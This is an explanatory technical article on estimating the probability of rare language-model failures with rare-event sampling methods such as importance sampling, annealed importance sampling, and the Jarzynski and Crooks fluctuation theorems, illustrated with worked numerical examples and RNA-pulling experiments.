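# Estimating the probability of rare AI failures with fluctuation theorems and rare-event sampling

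## Rare failures and the limits of counting them

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events too rare to measure by counting. Chemists use it to estimate how often a molecule changes from one stable shape to another, and engineers use it to estimate how often a reliable machine breaks. Many of its methods come from statistical physics. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. Other methods developed from fluctuation theorems, which are exact equations about small systems that an outside force drives out of equilibrium. The best known is the Jarzynski equality. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied rare-event methods to language models.

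Rare-event sampling methods carry over to estimating the probability that an AI system fails catastrophically, because they rest on probability theory and need no heat, energy or temperature. The reversal symmetry of fluctuation theorems mostly does not carry over, because it compares a process with the same process run backwards, and a language model adds words to a text but never removes any. The hardest obstacles have little to do with physics, so losing this symmetry matters less than it might seem. Nobody knows in advance which situations a deployed system will meet, and no method can estimate the probability of a kind of failure that nobody has thought to define.

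### A language model as a random process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the prompt (the user's input) and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the response begins with "the cat" with probability 0.05. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) call the complete sequence a trajectory, the physicist's word for the path of a system through time. An AI agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and what it observes between them.

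A failure event is the set of trajectories that count as failures. Dorman and colleagues compute a number from each trajectory's text and define the set as the trajectories whose number falls in a chosen range. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) similarly use a score and a threshold in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. A judge, usually another model, assigns the score.

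The estimated probability of failure depends on how the judge defines failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that grades harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts every response that the judge does not label safe and coherent as a failure, including harmless gibberish. The same model would get a different failure probability under each definition, and both would be correct for their own definitions. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a "catastrophe detector" with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, which the center did not know how to build.

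### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

If a model answers the same prompt many times, the long-run share of answers that fail is the failure probability for that prompt. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Users send different prompts, so the failure probability over an input distribution is the average of the per-prompt probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a model that always takes its most probable token. Its output is deterministic, so a given prompt triggers the failure every time or never, and the failure probability is the share of prompts that trigger it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the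 Alignment Research Center, treats the difference between random and deterministic outputs as minor, since the random draws can always be considered part of the input.

Two models with the same failure probability can be very different to test. Suppose every prompt fails once in a million tries in the first model, while in the second, one prompt in a million fails every time and the rest never fail. Both have a failure probability of 10^-6 over the input distribution. Sending one ordinary prompt a billion times would expose the first model's weakness but would almost certainly find no failures in the second. Anyone who stumbles on the second model's bad prompt can reproduce the failure at will.

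If each use fails independently with probability p, all n uses succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. In their version, each prompt has its own failure probability, and the aggregate risk is one minus the product of the prompts' success probabilities.

The chance of at least one failure differs from the expected number of failures, np. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the two as roughly equal for a million queries a day, each with a 10^-6 probability of producing a harmful output. The expected number of failures is then one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. The two figures are close only when np is small. At 10,000 queries, the chance is 0.00995 and the expected number is 0.01.

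Broadwater treats repeated runs of one prompt as independent yes/no trials, but calls this a practical approximation, because shared model state or temporary server conditions can make the outcomes correlated. Correlation leaves the expected number of failures at np, but it changes the chance of seeing at least one, because clustered failures leave more days without any.

### What counting costs

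The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is direct sampling, which means running the system N times and dividing the number of failures by N. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value, but when failures are rare, every individual estimate can be far from that value. If the true probability is 10^-6 and each experiment has 1,000 runs, about 999 in 1,000 experiments will produce no failures and give an estimate of zero. The remaining one will produce a failure and give an estimate of 0.001, which is 1,000 times too high.

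Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between an estimate and its mean. For direct sampling, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing its square root by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(Np)) (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014, *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*). For small p this is very nearly 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures turn up, and an error of 10% takes about 100 of them however rare they are. At p = 10^-6 that means 10^8 runs. Liu and colleagues put the need at around a million runs for p = 10^-5, which would yield about ten failures and so allows a larger relative error, near 32%.

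More often a test finds no failures. The probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, which stays above 5% as long as the failure probability p is below roughly 3/N (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). So N clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that p is less than about 3/N, or 0.003 for a thousand runs.

Whether 0.003 or 10^-6 is small depends on how often people use the system. ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using it by August 2026. The table uses a round figure of a billion uses a day.

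| Failure probability p | Runs for a 10% relative error | Clean runs to show, with 95% confidence, a probability below p | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^-6 | 100 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 10^-9 | 100 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Jones and colleagues report that typical evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A model that passes all of a thousand queries could still produce up to three million failures a day at this scale. Asking each question only once also misses many failures. Angell and colleagues found that safety-tuned models that refuse a harmful request on one try often comply at least once in 10,000 tries.

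A developer with enough money could pay for 100 million short responses, but it is harder to imagine one paying for 100 million agent runs that each last hours, or repeating the exercise for every new version and every kind of failure. Parulekar and Liu work with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, where they consider direct sampling infeasible, and the Alignment Research Center considers events so rare that billions of samples might not contain one. Hilton cares about such rare events because their probability can rise steeply when the inputs change.

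### Weights and Markov chains

Rare-event methods need fewer runs because they deliberately make failures common and then correct for the change. The simplest correction is the importance weight. Samples come from a proposal distribution, in which failures are frequent, and each failure is weighted by its original probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001, and a modified version fails half the time. Each failure of the modified version then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 100 runs about 50 fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, the true probability. The relative error is 10%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs to match it.

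Angell and colleagues use this estimator with a modified language model as the proposal. The estimator is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure the original model can. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the failures the proposal cannot produce, and the samples contain no sign of the omission.

The example is simpler than real cases because all its failures have the same weight. Two harmful texts can have very different weights, and then a few samples dominate the sum. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision as the weighted set. A common formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 samples, one with weight 1 and 99 with weight 0.01, this gives 1.99²/1.0099, or about 3.9.

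The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can draw from that distribution directly, and computing the weight requires already knowing p. But one can often approach a distribution of this kind through a long series of small steps, which requires Markov chains.

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Imagine a printer that is either idle or busy. If it is idle, it is certain to be busy a minute later; if it is busy, it becomes idle with probability 1/3. Over a long day it spends a quarter of its minutes idle and three quarters busy, whichever way it started. Those proportions are the chain's stationary distribution: once the probabilities have these values, another step leaves them unchanged. (A language model writing a response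 is also a Markov chain, provided the "state" means the prompt and all the text so far.)

The printer also satisfies detailed balance, which means that in the stationary state every jump is as frequent as its reverse. Jumps from idle to busy happen in 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 of all minutes, and jumps from busy to idle in 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green, spending a minute on each, lacks this property. It has a stationary distribution, a third for each colour, but it goes from amber to red and never from red to amber. A viewer could therefore tell that a film of the light was running backwards, but could not tell this from a film of the printer.

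Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a desired distribution and builds a chain that has it as its stationary distribution. The usual method, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, proposes a random change to the current state and accepts it with a probability chosen so that detailed balance holds. To make the printer from the earlier example busy three times as often as idle, the algorithm can propose a switch every minute, always accept a switch to busy, and accept a switch to idle one time in three. Dorman and colleagues build such chains over whole responses, proposing changes by cutting the text at some point and letting the model write a new ending.

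Successive states of such a chain resemble each other, so a thousand steps give less information than a thousand independent samples. The recipe is convenient because it uses only the ratio between the probabilities of two states. A distribution that favours failures usually comes as a set of weights that do not add up to one, and dividing by their total, the normalising constant, would mean summing over every possible text. The constant cancels in the ratio, so the chain can run without it. But this also means that running the chain does not give the constant's value, and without that value even a large collection of sampled failures does not show how probable failure was in the first place. Physicists compute ratios of normalising constants when they measure free energies, and the Jarzynski equality is one way to get them.

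## What the Jarzynski equality and the Crooks theorem say

Both theorems concern a small system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force changes its conditions. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation* (1999), gives the example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston, whose walls hold the gas at a constant temperature by letting heat in and out. A machine repeatedly pushes the piston in at the same speed, but the amount of work it does varies because the molecules start in a different arrangement each time.

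### Work, heat and free energy

With the piston fixed, the gas settles into equilibrium. The probability of finding it in a state x with energy E(x) is e^(−E(x))/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the sum of e^(−E(x)) over all states. Energies are in units of kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. A state with ln 9 more energy than another is one-ninth as probable.

The free energy is F = −ln Z. If the system starts with energy function E₀ and ends with E₁, the free-energy difference is ΔF = −ln(Z₁/Z₀). The energy need not be physical. Hack, Gottwald and Braun (2022) point out in *Jarzyski's equality and Crooks' fluctuation theorem for general Markov chains* that any distribution that gives every state a positive probability can be described by an energy function equal to minus the logarithm of the probability.

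Work is the change in the system's energy when the energy function changes and the state stays the same, as when the piston moves. Heat is the change in energy when the state changes and the energy function stays the same, as when a molecule speeds up by hitting a warm wall. In a process that alternates between the two, the work in step i is Eᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − Eᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁) and the heat is Eᵢ(xᵢ) − Eᵢ(xᵢ₋₁). The total work W and the total heat Q add up to the total change in energy, which is the first law of thermodynamics.

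If the piston moves extremely slowly, the gas stays in equilibrium and every repetition requires the same work, W = ΔF. At any higher speed, the gas lags behind the piston and the average work exceeds ΔF. Physicists call the excess, W − ΔF, dissipated work. Its average is never negative, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics.

### The Jarzynski equality

Until 1997, the average work in a fast process gave only an upper bound on ΔF. Jarzynski, in *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences* (1997), proved that a different average gives the exact value:

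⟨e^(−W)⟩ = e^(−ΔF)

The angle brackets stand for the average over infinitely many runs, each starting in equilibrium. The right-hand side is the ratio of normalising constants, Z₁/Z₀. The equality holds for any speed and any route from the first energy function to the last, even though individual values of W depend on both.

We can check the Jarzynski equality on a system with two states, A and B. Both energies are 0 at first, so each state has probability 1/2 and the normalising constant Z₀ is 2. Then the energy of B jumps to ln 9. The work W is 0 for a run that was in A and ln 9 for a run that was in B, so the average of e^(−W) is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 5/9. The new normalising constant is Z₁ = 1 + 1/9 = 10/9, so Z₁/Z₀ is also 5/9.

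The free-energy difference ΔF is −ln(5/9), or about 0.59. The average work is half of ln 9, about 1.10, so the average dissipated work is about 0.51. In half of the runs the work is zero, which is less than ΔF. The second law, ⟨W⟩ ≥ ΔF, allows this because it restricts only the average. It follows from the Jarzynski equality because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average.

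When the energy function changes in a single jump, as it does here, the equality is the same as the importance weighting in the previous section. The samples come from the old distribution, and the weight e^(−W) converts them to the new one, up to the normalising constants. *Stochastic normalizing flows as non-equilibrium transformations* (Caselle, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) identifies this limit with standard statistical reweighting. Jarzynski showed that the weights remain correct when the change is split into many smaller ones and the system moves between them.

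### Why it holds for a Markov chain

Suppose the energy function changes from E₀ to E₁, then the system makes a random move, then the energy function changes to E₂, and so on up to Eₙ. Each run starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by e^(−w) whenever a change takes work w, so its final weight is e^(−W), where W is the total work. Let g(x) be the probability that a run is in state x, multiplied by the average weight of the runs there. At the end, the sum of g(x) over all states is ⟨e^(−W)⟩.

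1. At the start all weights are 1, so g(x) = e^(−E₀(x))/Z₀. This step assumes that the runs start in equilibrium for E₀.
2. The energy function changes to E₁. A run in state x costs work E₁(x) − E₀(x), and multiplying by the new weight gives g(x) = e^(−E₁(x))/Z₀. This step uses only the definition of work, with finite energies.
3. The system moves at random. This step assumes that the move depends only on the present state (the Markov property), so that heavily and lightly weighted runs in the same state move in the same way. It also assumes that the equilibrium distribution for E₁ is stationary under the move. Since g is a constant multiple of that distribution, the move leaves g unchanged.
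4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to Eₙ gives g(x) = e^(−Eₙ(x))/Z₀. The sum over all states is Zₙ/Z₀, which is e^(−ΔF).

The proof is a discrete version of a continuous-time proof in Jarzynski's *Equilibrium free energy differences from nonequilibrium measurements* (1997). Jarzynski called the stationarity assumption "detailed balance" but noted that the usual condition of that name is stronger. None of the four steps involves comparing a jump with its reverse, so the moves can be one-way, like those of the traffic light. *Jarzynski's equality, fluctuation theorems, and variance reduction* (Hartmann, Schütte and Zhang, 2018) proves the equality for continuous random motion that may also be irreversible.

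The two-state system illustrates the proof if the energy of B rises in two stages, first to ln 3 and then to ln 9, with one random move in between. The move follows the same rule as the earlier printer, so a system in B always goes to A, and a system in A goes to B one time in three. This rule's stationary distribution is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, which is the equilibrium distribution when B has energy ln 3.

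| Path | Probability | Work | e^(−W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, then B | 1/6 | ln 3 | 1/3 |
| B, then A | 1/2 | ln 3 | 1/3 |

The average of e^(−W) is 1/3 + 1/18 + 1/6, which is again 5/9. The average work has fallen from 1.10 to 0.73, so the gentler process dissipates only about 0.14.

After the move, 5/6 of the runs are in A, whereas equilibrium would put 3/4 there, so the system is out of equilibrium. The weights correct for this. The runs in A have a total weighted probability of 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, and those in B have 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, which gives the equilibrium ratio of 3 to 1. Jarzynski observed that the weighted distribution matches the equilibrium distribution at every moment, however fast the change.

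### An exact average that can be hard to estimate

The equality is exact for infinitely many runs. With a finite number, the estimate can be badly wrong, because the runs with the lowest work have the largest weights and may be very rare. Jarzynski warned in his first paper on the equality that if W varies by much more than kT from run to run, the number of runs needed becomes unreasonably large.

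A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of work shows how quickly this happens. The average dissipated work is half the variance of W, and the runs that contribute most to the average of e^(−W) have a W below the mean by the whole variance. With a standard deviation of 1, those runs lie one standard deviation below the mean and are common. If the standard deviation is 5, the average dissipated work is 12.5 and those runs lie five standard deviations below the mean. Only about one run in 3.5 million falls that low, so someone with a thousand runs would almost certainly see none of them and would overestimate ΔF.

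Slower changes help because they dissipate less, but each run then takes longer. It also helps to run the process backwards as well and combine the two sets of results using the Crooks theorem.

### The Crooks theorem

For the gas, the reverse process starts in equilibrium with the piston pushed in, and the machine pulls it out at the same speed. Let P_F(W) be the probability that the forward process costs work W, and P_R(−W) the probability that the reverse process costs −W, meaning that the machine gets W back. The Crooks theorem relates them:

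P_F(W)/P_R(−W) = e^(W−ΔF)

In the two-state example with a single jump, the reverse process starts in equilibrium with B at energy ln 9, so A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1. When the energy of B drops back to 0, a run in B returns work ln 9, so P_R(−ln 9) = 0.1. The forward process requires work ln 9 with probability 0.5. The ratio of the forward probability to the reverse probability is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which equals e^(W−ΔF) = 9 × 5/9. At W = 0 the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, which also equals e^(W−ΔF).

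The proof compares one path, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, with the same path in reverse. The forward process changes the energy function and then moves, so the reverse process has to move first and then change the energy function back. Write Mᵢ(x→y) for the probability that the i-th move takes the system from x to y. The two paths have these probabilities:

Forward: e^(−E₀(x₀))/Z₀ × M₁(x₀→x₁) × … × Mₙ(xₙ₋₁→xₙ)

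Reverse: e^(−Eₙ(xₙ))/Zₙ × Mₙ(xₙ→xₙ₋₁) × … × M₁(x₁→x₀)

The first factors require both processes to start in equilibrium, each for its own energy function. Their ratio is Zₙ/Z₀ times e^(Eₙ(xₙ)−E₀(x₀)), which by the first law is e^(−ΔF) × e^(W+Q). The Markov property lets us write the rest as products. If detailed balance holds, meaning that every jump is as frequent as its reverse in equilibrium, then Mᵢ(xᵢ₋₁→xᵢ)/Mᵢ(xᵢ→xᵢ₋₁) equals e raised to minus the heat taken in during that move, so the moves together contribute e^(−Q). The heat cancels, and the forward path is e^(W−ΔF) times as probable as its reverse. Adding up all the paths that require the same work W gives the theorem, since each reversed path requires work −W.

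The order of moves and changes to the energy function is easy to get wrong in a program. Hack and colleagues show that if the reverse process also changes the energy function before each move, the theorem needs an extra condition, and they construct a case where the condition doesn't hold and the theorem fails.

The Jarzynski equality follows from the Crooks theorem, which can be rearranged as P_F(W)e^(−W) = e^(−ΔF)P_R(−W). Summing both sides over all values of W gives ⟨e^(−W)⟩ = e^(−ΔF), because the probabilities P_R(−W) add up to one. This derivation relies on detailed balance, which the direct proof did not need, so a process can satisfy the Jarzynski equality without satisfying the Crooks theorem.

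### Pulling RNA apart

Free-energy differences matter to chemists because they determine how stable a molecule's shape is. Fluctuation theorems are now a routine way to estimate them, according to *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026). In a well-known laboratory test, Collin, Ritort and colleagues used optical tweezers, which grip microscopic objects with laser light, to pull open single RNA molecules and let them refold (*Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, 2005). Very slow pulling would have given ΔF directly, but the instrument drifts over long measurements.

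The team first pulled a hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, 1,210 times in all at three speeds. From the slowest speed to the fastest, the average work of unfolding rose from 110.9 to 115.7 kT, and the average work recovered on refolding fell from 108.7 to 104.1 kT. By the Crooks theorem, the distributions of unfolding and refolding work should cross where W = ΔF, whatever the speed. They crossed at 110.3 ± 0.5 kT at all three speeds. After subtracting the energy that went into stretching the strand and its attachments, the team obtained a free energy of 37.2 kilocalories per mole for the unfolding itself, compared with the 38 that standard software predicted.

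A free-energy difference of 110.3 kT corresponds to a ratio of normalising constants near 10^-48, which is far too small to estimate by counting. About a thousand pulls were enough to estimate it, despite its small size, because the process dissipated only a few kT.

ΔF was harder to estimate for a second molecule, in which three helices meet. Unfolding it dissipated about 36 kT on average. The logarithm of P_F(W)/P_R(−W) was still linear in W, with a slope of 1.06 where the theorem requires 1. But the Jarzynski equality gave ΔF = 155.2 from the unfolding runs alone and 149.3 from the refolding runs alone. This difference of 5.9 corresponds to a factor of about 365 in the ratio of normalising constants. The team's best estimate, 154.1, came from Bennett's acceptance ratio, a method that weights the runs in both directions to minimise the error.

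*Folding Free Energy Determination of an RNA Three-Way Junction Using Fluctuation Theorems* (Aspas-Caceres, Rico-Pasto and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in another RNA with high dissipation. Estimates from one direction were strongly biased, and estimates that used both directions were better. The paper also reports that pulling faster can be better when total laboratory time is fixed. Each pull dissipates more, but the larger number of pulls catches more of the rare low-work runs.

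Most rare-event problems in AI have no counterpart to the refolding runs, because the reverse process must start with samples from the final distribution, and producing those samples is usually the hard part.

### Entropy production and steady states

Both theorems belong to a larger family of theorems about entropy production. For a system that obeys detailed balance, the entropy production of a path, ω, is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability to that of its reverse. In the processes described so far, it equals the dissipated work, W − ΔF. The Crooks theorem then becomes P_F(ω)/P_R(−ω) = e^ω, and the Jarzynski equality becomes ⟨e^(−ω)⟩ = 1. Physicists call a theorem of the first form detailed, because it holds for each value of ω, and one of the second form integral, because it concerns a single average.

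*Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (Bandyopadhyay and Ghosh, 2025) traces an early detailed theorem to Denis Evans and Debra Searles's 1994 work on fluids under shear. A fluid between two walls that slide past each other settles into a nonequilibrium steady state, in which the probabilities of its states stay constant while it keeps giving off heat. The reverse process is a mirror image of the forward one, so the same distribution P describes both, and the theorem becomes P(ω)/P(−ω) = e^ω.

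Suppose a faulty traffic light moves on to the next colour each minute with probability 0.9 and slips back to the previous one with probability 0.1. Each colour still shows a third of the time. A step forwards produces entropy ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, and a step backwards produces −ln 9. Over two minutes, the light takes two steps forwards with probability 0.81 and two steps backwards with probability 0.01. The ratio of these probabilities is 81, or e^(2 ln 9), which matches the theorem. An ordinary traffic light never steps back, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

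Crooks considered the steady-state version exact but of little practical use, because there is no independent way to calculate the probability of a state away from equilibrium. Experimenters can instead measure the heat given off, which approximates the entropy production well over long periods. Integral theorems hold more widely. *Realm of Validity of the Crooks Relation* (2010) confirms one for systems driven out of a steady state, whether or not the process is reversible, though it uses a different measure of entropy production.

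The symmetry of the detailed theorems relates the probability of producing a given amount of entropy to the probability of consuming the same amount. For the faulty traffic light, it determines how often the light runs backwards compared with forwards, but not how often the light is red. A rare state need not involve unusual entropy production, so the symmetry does not give its probability. The free-energy difference is more useful here because it compares two sums over states, and we can choose the energy function that determines the second sum.

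## Writing a failure probability as a free-energy difference

A failure probability becomes a free-energy difference if we give infinite energy to every trajectory that does not fail. Let the original distribution have the energy function E₀, so that a trajectory x has probability e^(−E₀(x))/Z₀. Let the final energy E₁(x) equal E₀(x) if x is a failure and infinity if it is not. Since e^(−∞) is zero, the final normalising constant Z₁ is the sum of e^(−E₀(x)) over the failures alone. Therefore

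Z₁/Z₀ = P(failure), and ΔF = −ln P(failure).

A failure probability of 10^-6 corresponds to a free-energy difference of 13.8. For a language model, E₀(x) can be the negative log probability of the response, which makes Z₀ equal to 1.

The Jarzynski equality requires a starting distribution that can produce everything the final one can. Energies can be infinite at the end of the process, because a run that reaches an infinite energy gets the weight e^(−∞) = 0 and adds nothing to the average, but they cannot be infinite at the start. A reverse process that began with failures and then removed the barrier would always take zero work, so the average of e^(−W) would be 1, whereas the equality would require 1/p.

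If the energy changes in a single jump, the work is zero for a failure and infinite for anything else. Averaging e^(−W) is then the same as direct sampling, so the equality alone does not make the estimate more efficient. Any gain in efficiency has to come from the choice of starting distribution or the route between the two energy functions.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose a system's score X is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when X exceeds 5. The failure probability is about 2.9 × 10^-7, so direct sampling needs about 3.5 × 10^8 samples for a relative error of 10%.

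A Gaussian centred at 5 is a much better proposal distribution, since half of its samples are failures. Each failure x gets the importance weight e^(12.5−5x), and every other sample counts as zero. About 570 samples give a relative error of 10%. This proposal is a tilted distribution, because multiplying the standard Gaussian by e^(5x) and renormalising it moves its centre to 5. The 12.5 in the weight comes from the normalising constant, e^12.5.

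Tilting further makes failures even more common but the estimate much worse.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of samples that fail | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct sampling) | 0.0000003 | 350 million |
| 5 | 0.5 | 570 |
| 10 | 0.9999997 | 120 million |

Half of all values above 5 lie below 5.13, but a Gaussian centred at 10 almost never produces a value that low. Someone who drew 570 samples from this Gaussian would probably find that all of them were failures and get an estimate of the failure probability more than 10,000 times too low.

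A high failure rate under the proposal therefore does not guarantee accuracy. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the relative error to vanish. A failure drawn from the original system has a probability density among that system's failures and a density under the proposal. The relative error vanishes if and only if the ratio of the first density to the second becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. For a failure at 5.13, the ratio is about 3.5 million under direct sampling, 7 for the proposal centred at 5, and 950,000 for the one centred at 10.

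### Annealed importance sampling

The tilted distribution in this example is easy to sample and its normalising constant is known, but in most systems neither is true. Annealed importance sampling instead starts from the original distribution and moves towards the failures in stages. Neal (1998) developed the method for statistics in *Annealed Importance Sampling* and noted that Jarzynski had independently found essentially the same method.

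The user chooses a series of energy functions E₀, E₁, …, Eₙ. With a score function, one natural choice is to add a penalty to E₀ that is proportional to how far the score falls short of failure, and to raise the penalty a little at each stage. The last energy function makes it infinite. One run then goes as follows:

1. Draw x₀ from the original distribution and set the log weight L to 0.
2. For the next stage k, add Eₖ₋₁(xₖ₋₁) − Eₖ(xₖ₋₁) to L.
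3. Unless this was the last stage, move from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ using one or more steps of a Markov chain that leaves the distribution proportional to e^(−Eₖ) unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the energy function is Eₙ, then record e^L.

The average of e^L over many independent runs, where L is a run's final log weight, estimates Zₙ/Z₀, which is the failure probability. Step 2 adds minus the work to the log weight, so L = −W, and the average of e^L is the average of e^(−W) in the Jarzynski equality.

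Neal's proof treats the whole path as a single importance sample. The target is a distribution over paths that start from the final distribution and follow the Markov chain backwards. Like the earlier proof of the Jarzynski equality, Neal's does not require the moves to reach equilibrium. Neal later emphasised this point in *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling*.

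For the Gaussian example, we can raise the tilt from 0 to 5 in 25 equal stages and then impose the threshold. If every move produced an independent draw, the tilting stages would give the log weight a variance of 1. A relative error of 10% would take about 1,700 runs of 25 moves each, or 43,000 moves. This is more than the 570 samples above because the runs also have to estimate the normalising constant, but counting would need about 8,000 times as many samples. Raising the tilt in one jump would give the log weight a variance of 25, and the same precision would take about 5 × 10^13 runs, far more than counting needs.

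In practice, moves do not produce independent draws, so users must decide how to divide their computing time between stages and moves. In Neal's tests, many stages with few moves each worked better than fewer stages with more moves. Neal also estimated that, under idealised assumptions, the computing time needed grows in proportion to the number of variables in the system, whereas for importance sampling in a single jump it grows exponentially.

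### What dissipated work costs

If the work is Gaussian with variance σ², the relative variance of a single run's weight is e^(σ²) − 1. Dividing this by the number of runs gives the square of the relative error.

| Variance of the work, σ² | Average dissipated work | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 170 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 10 | 5 × 10^10 |

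In *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, Jarzynski showed that the rare low-work runs that dominate the average are typical runs of the reverse process, played backwards. For a failure probability, the reverse process starts with a failure and lets the system relax into ordinary behaviour, so the dominant runs look like a normal recovery played backwards.

The number of runs needed to see one of the dominant runs is therefore roughly e raised to the average work dissipated by the *reverse* process. Jarzynski's example is a piston that very quickly compresses a gas into half its box. The dominant runs are those in which every particle happens to start in the half that the piston does not sweep. Seeing one takes about 2^n runs for n particles, or about a million for 20 particles. The rule also gives the number of runs needed to estimate p by counting failures.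 When the energy changes in one jump, the reverse process requires no work and dissipates ln(1/p), so the number of runs is about 1/p.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a matching result in statistics, that about e^D samples are necessary and sufficient. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the target's probabilities to the proposal's, taken over samples from the target. For Gaussian work with variance σ², D is σ²/2, so a variance of 20 gives e^10, or about 22,000 runs.

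The figure of 22,000 runs is far below the 5 × 10^10 in the table because the two measure different things. With many fewer than 22,000 runs, the estimate is usually much too low. Guaranteeing a standard error of 10% takes 5 × 10^10 runs because the variance includes extremely rare runs with enormous weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the variance can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

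Even so, Hartmann and colleagues warn that a schedule with the lowest average work does not necessarily give the estimate with the smallest variance.

### The bias in log p

The estimate of p is unbiased, but the estimate of its logarithm is too low on average. Most experiments miss the dominant runs and underestimate p, while a few catch one and overestimate it by a large factor. These errors balance in p, but taking logarithms shrinks the large overestimates. Zuckerman and Woolf proved in *Systematic Finite-Sampling Inaccuracy in Free Energy Differences and Other Nonlinear Quantities* that, for any distribution of work, the average estimate of ΔF is too high for any finite number of runs and falls towards the true value as the number grows, unless the work never varies.

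With a single run, the bias equals the average dissipated work, as *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (2011) shows. For Gaussian work with a variance of 20, the estimate of ln p is then too low by 10 on average, which corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in p. Palassini and Ritort (2011), in *Improving free-energy estimates from unidirectional work measurements*, give an approximate formula for larger experiments. It puts the bias at about 2.9 for 100 runs and 1.6 for 1,000 runs, or factors of about 19 and 5. Even with 22,000 runs, a factor of about 2 remains. These errors make a system look safer than it is. (If an experiment finds no failures at all, the estimate of ln p is minus infinity.)

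Palassini and Ritort also proposed a correction, which fits a curve to the low-work tail of the data and subtracts the bias that the curve implies. They tested it by pulling open DNA hairpins. For one that dissipated about 14 kT, the uncorrected estimate from 36 unfolding runs was 5.8 kT too high, while the corrected estimate agreed with the two-directional one after as few as five runs. For a hairpin with more dissipation and a less Gaussian tail, the corrected estimate depended strongly on the shape they assumed for the curve. The correction is least reliable when the bias is large, because it extrapolates beyond the observed runs.

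### Failures that annealing misses

A system can have several unrelated ways to fail, and the Markov chain may be unable to move between them. Neal tested annealed importance sampling on a distribution with two separate peaks, one of which held two thirds of the probability. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in the larger peak, but those runs had large weights, so the estimated normalising constant, 0.000766, was still close to the true value of 0.000744.

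With only 100 runs, there would have been a 7% chance of missing the larger peak. Neal simulated this by using 100 runs that had all ended in the smaller one. The estimate fell to 0.000228, with an apparent standard error of 0.000020. Using two or four times as many stages in the full experiment made little difference, because the runs had already settled in the smaller peak before the larger one became important.

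In *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, Guo, Tao and Chen (2025) bound the computation that such problems require. They first considered an idealized Jarzynski estimator, in which the system moves continuously and the work is computed exactly. They proved that a run of duration 32A/ε² gives an estimate with a relative error of at most ε, with probability at least 3/4. The action A measures how far and how fast probability has to move as one distribution turns into the other. For a relative error of 10%, the duration is 3,200A.

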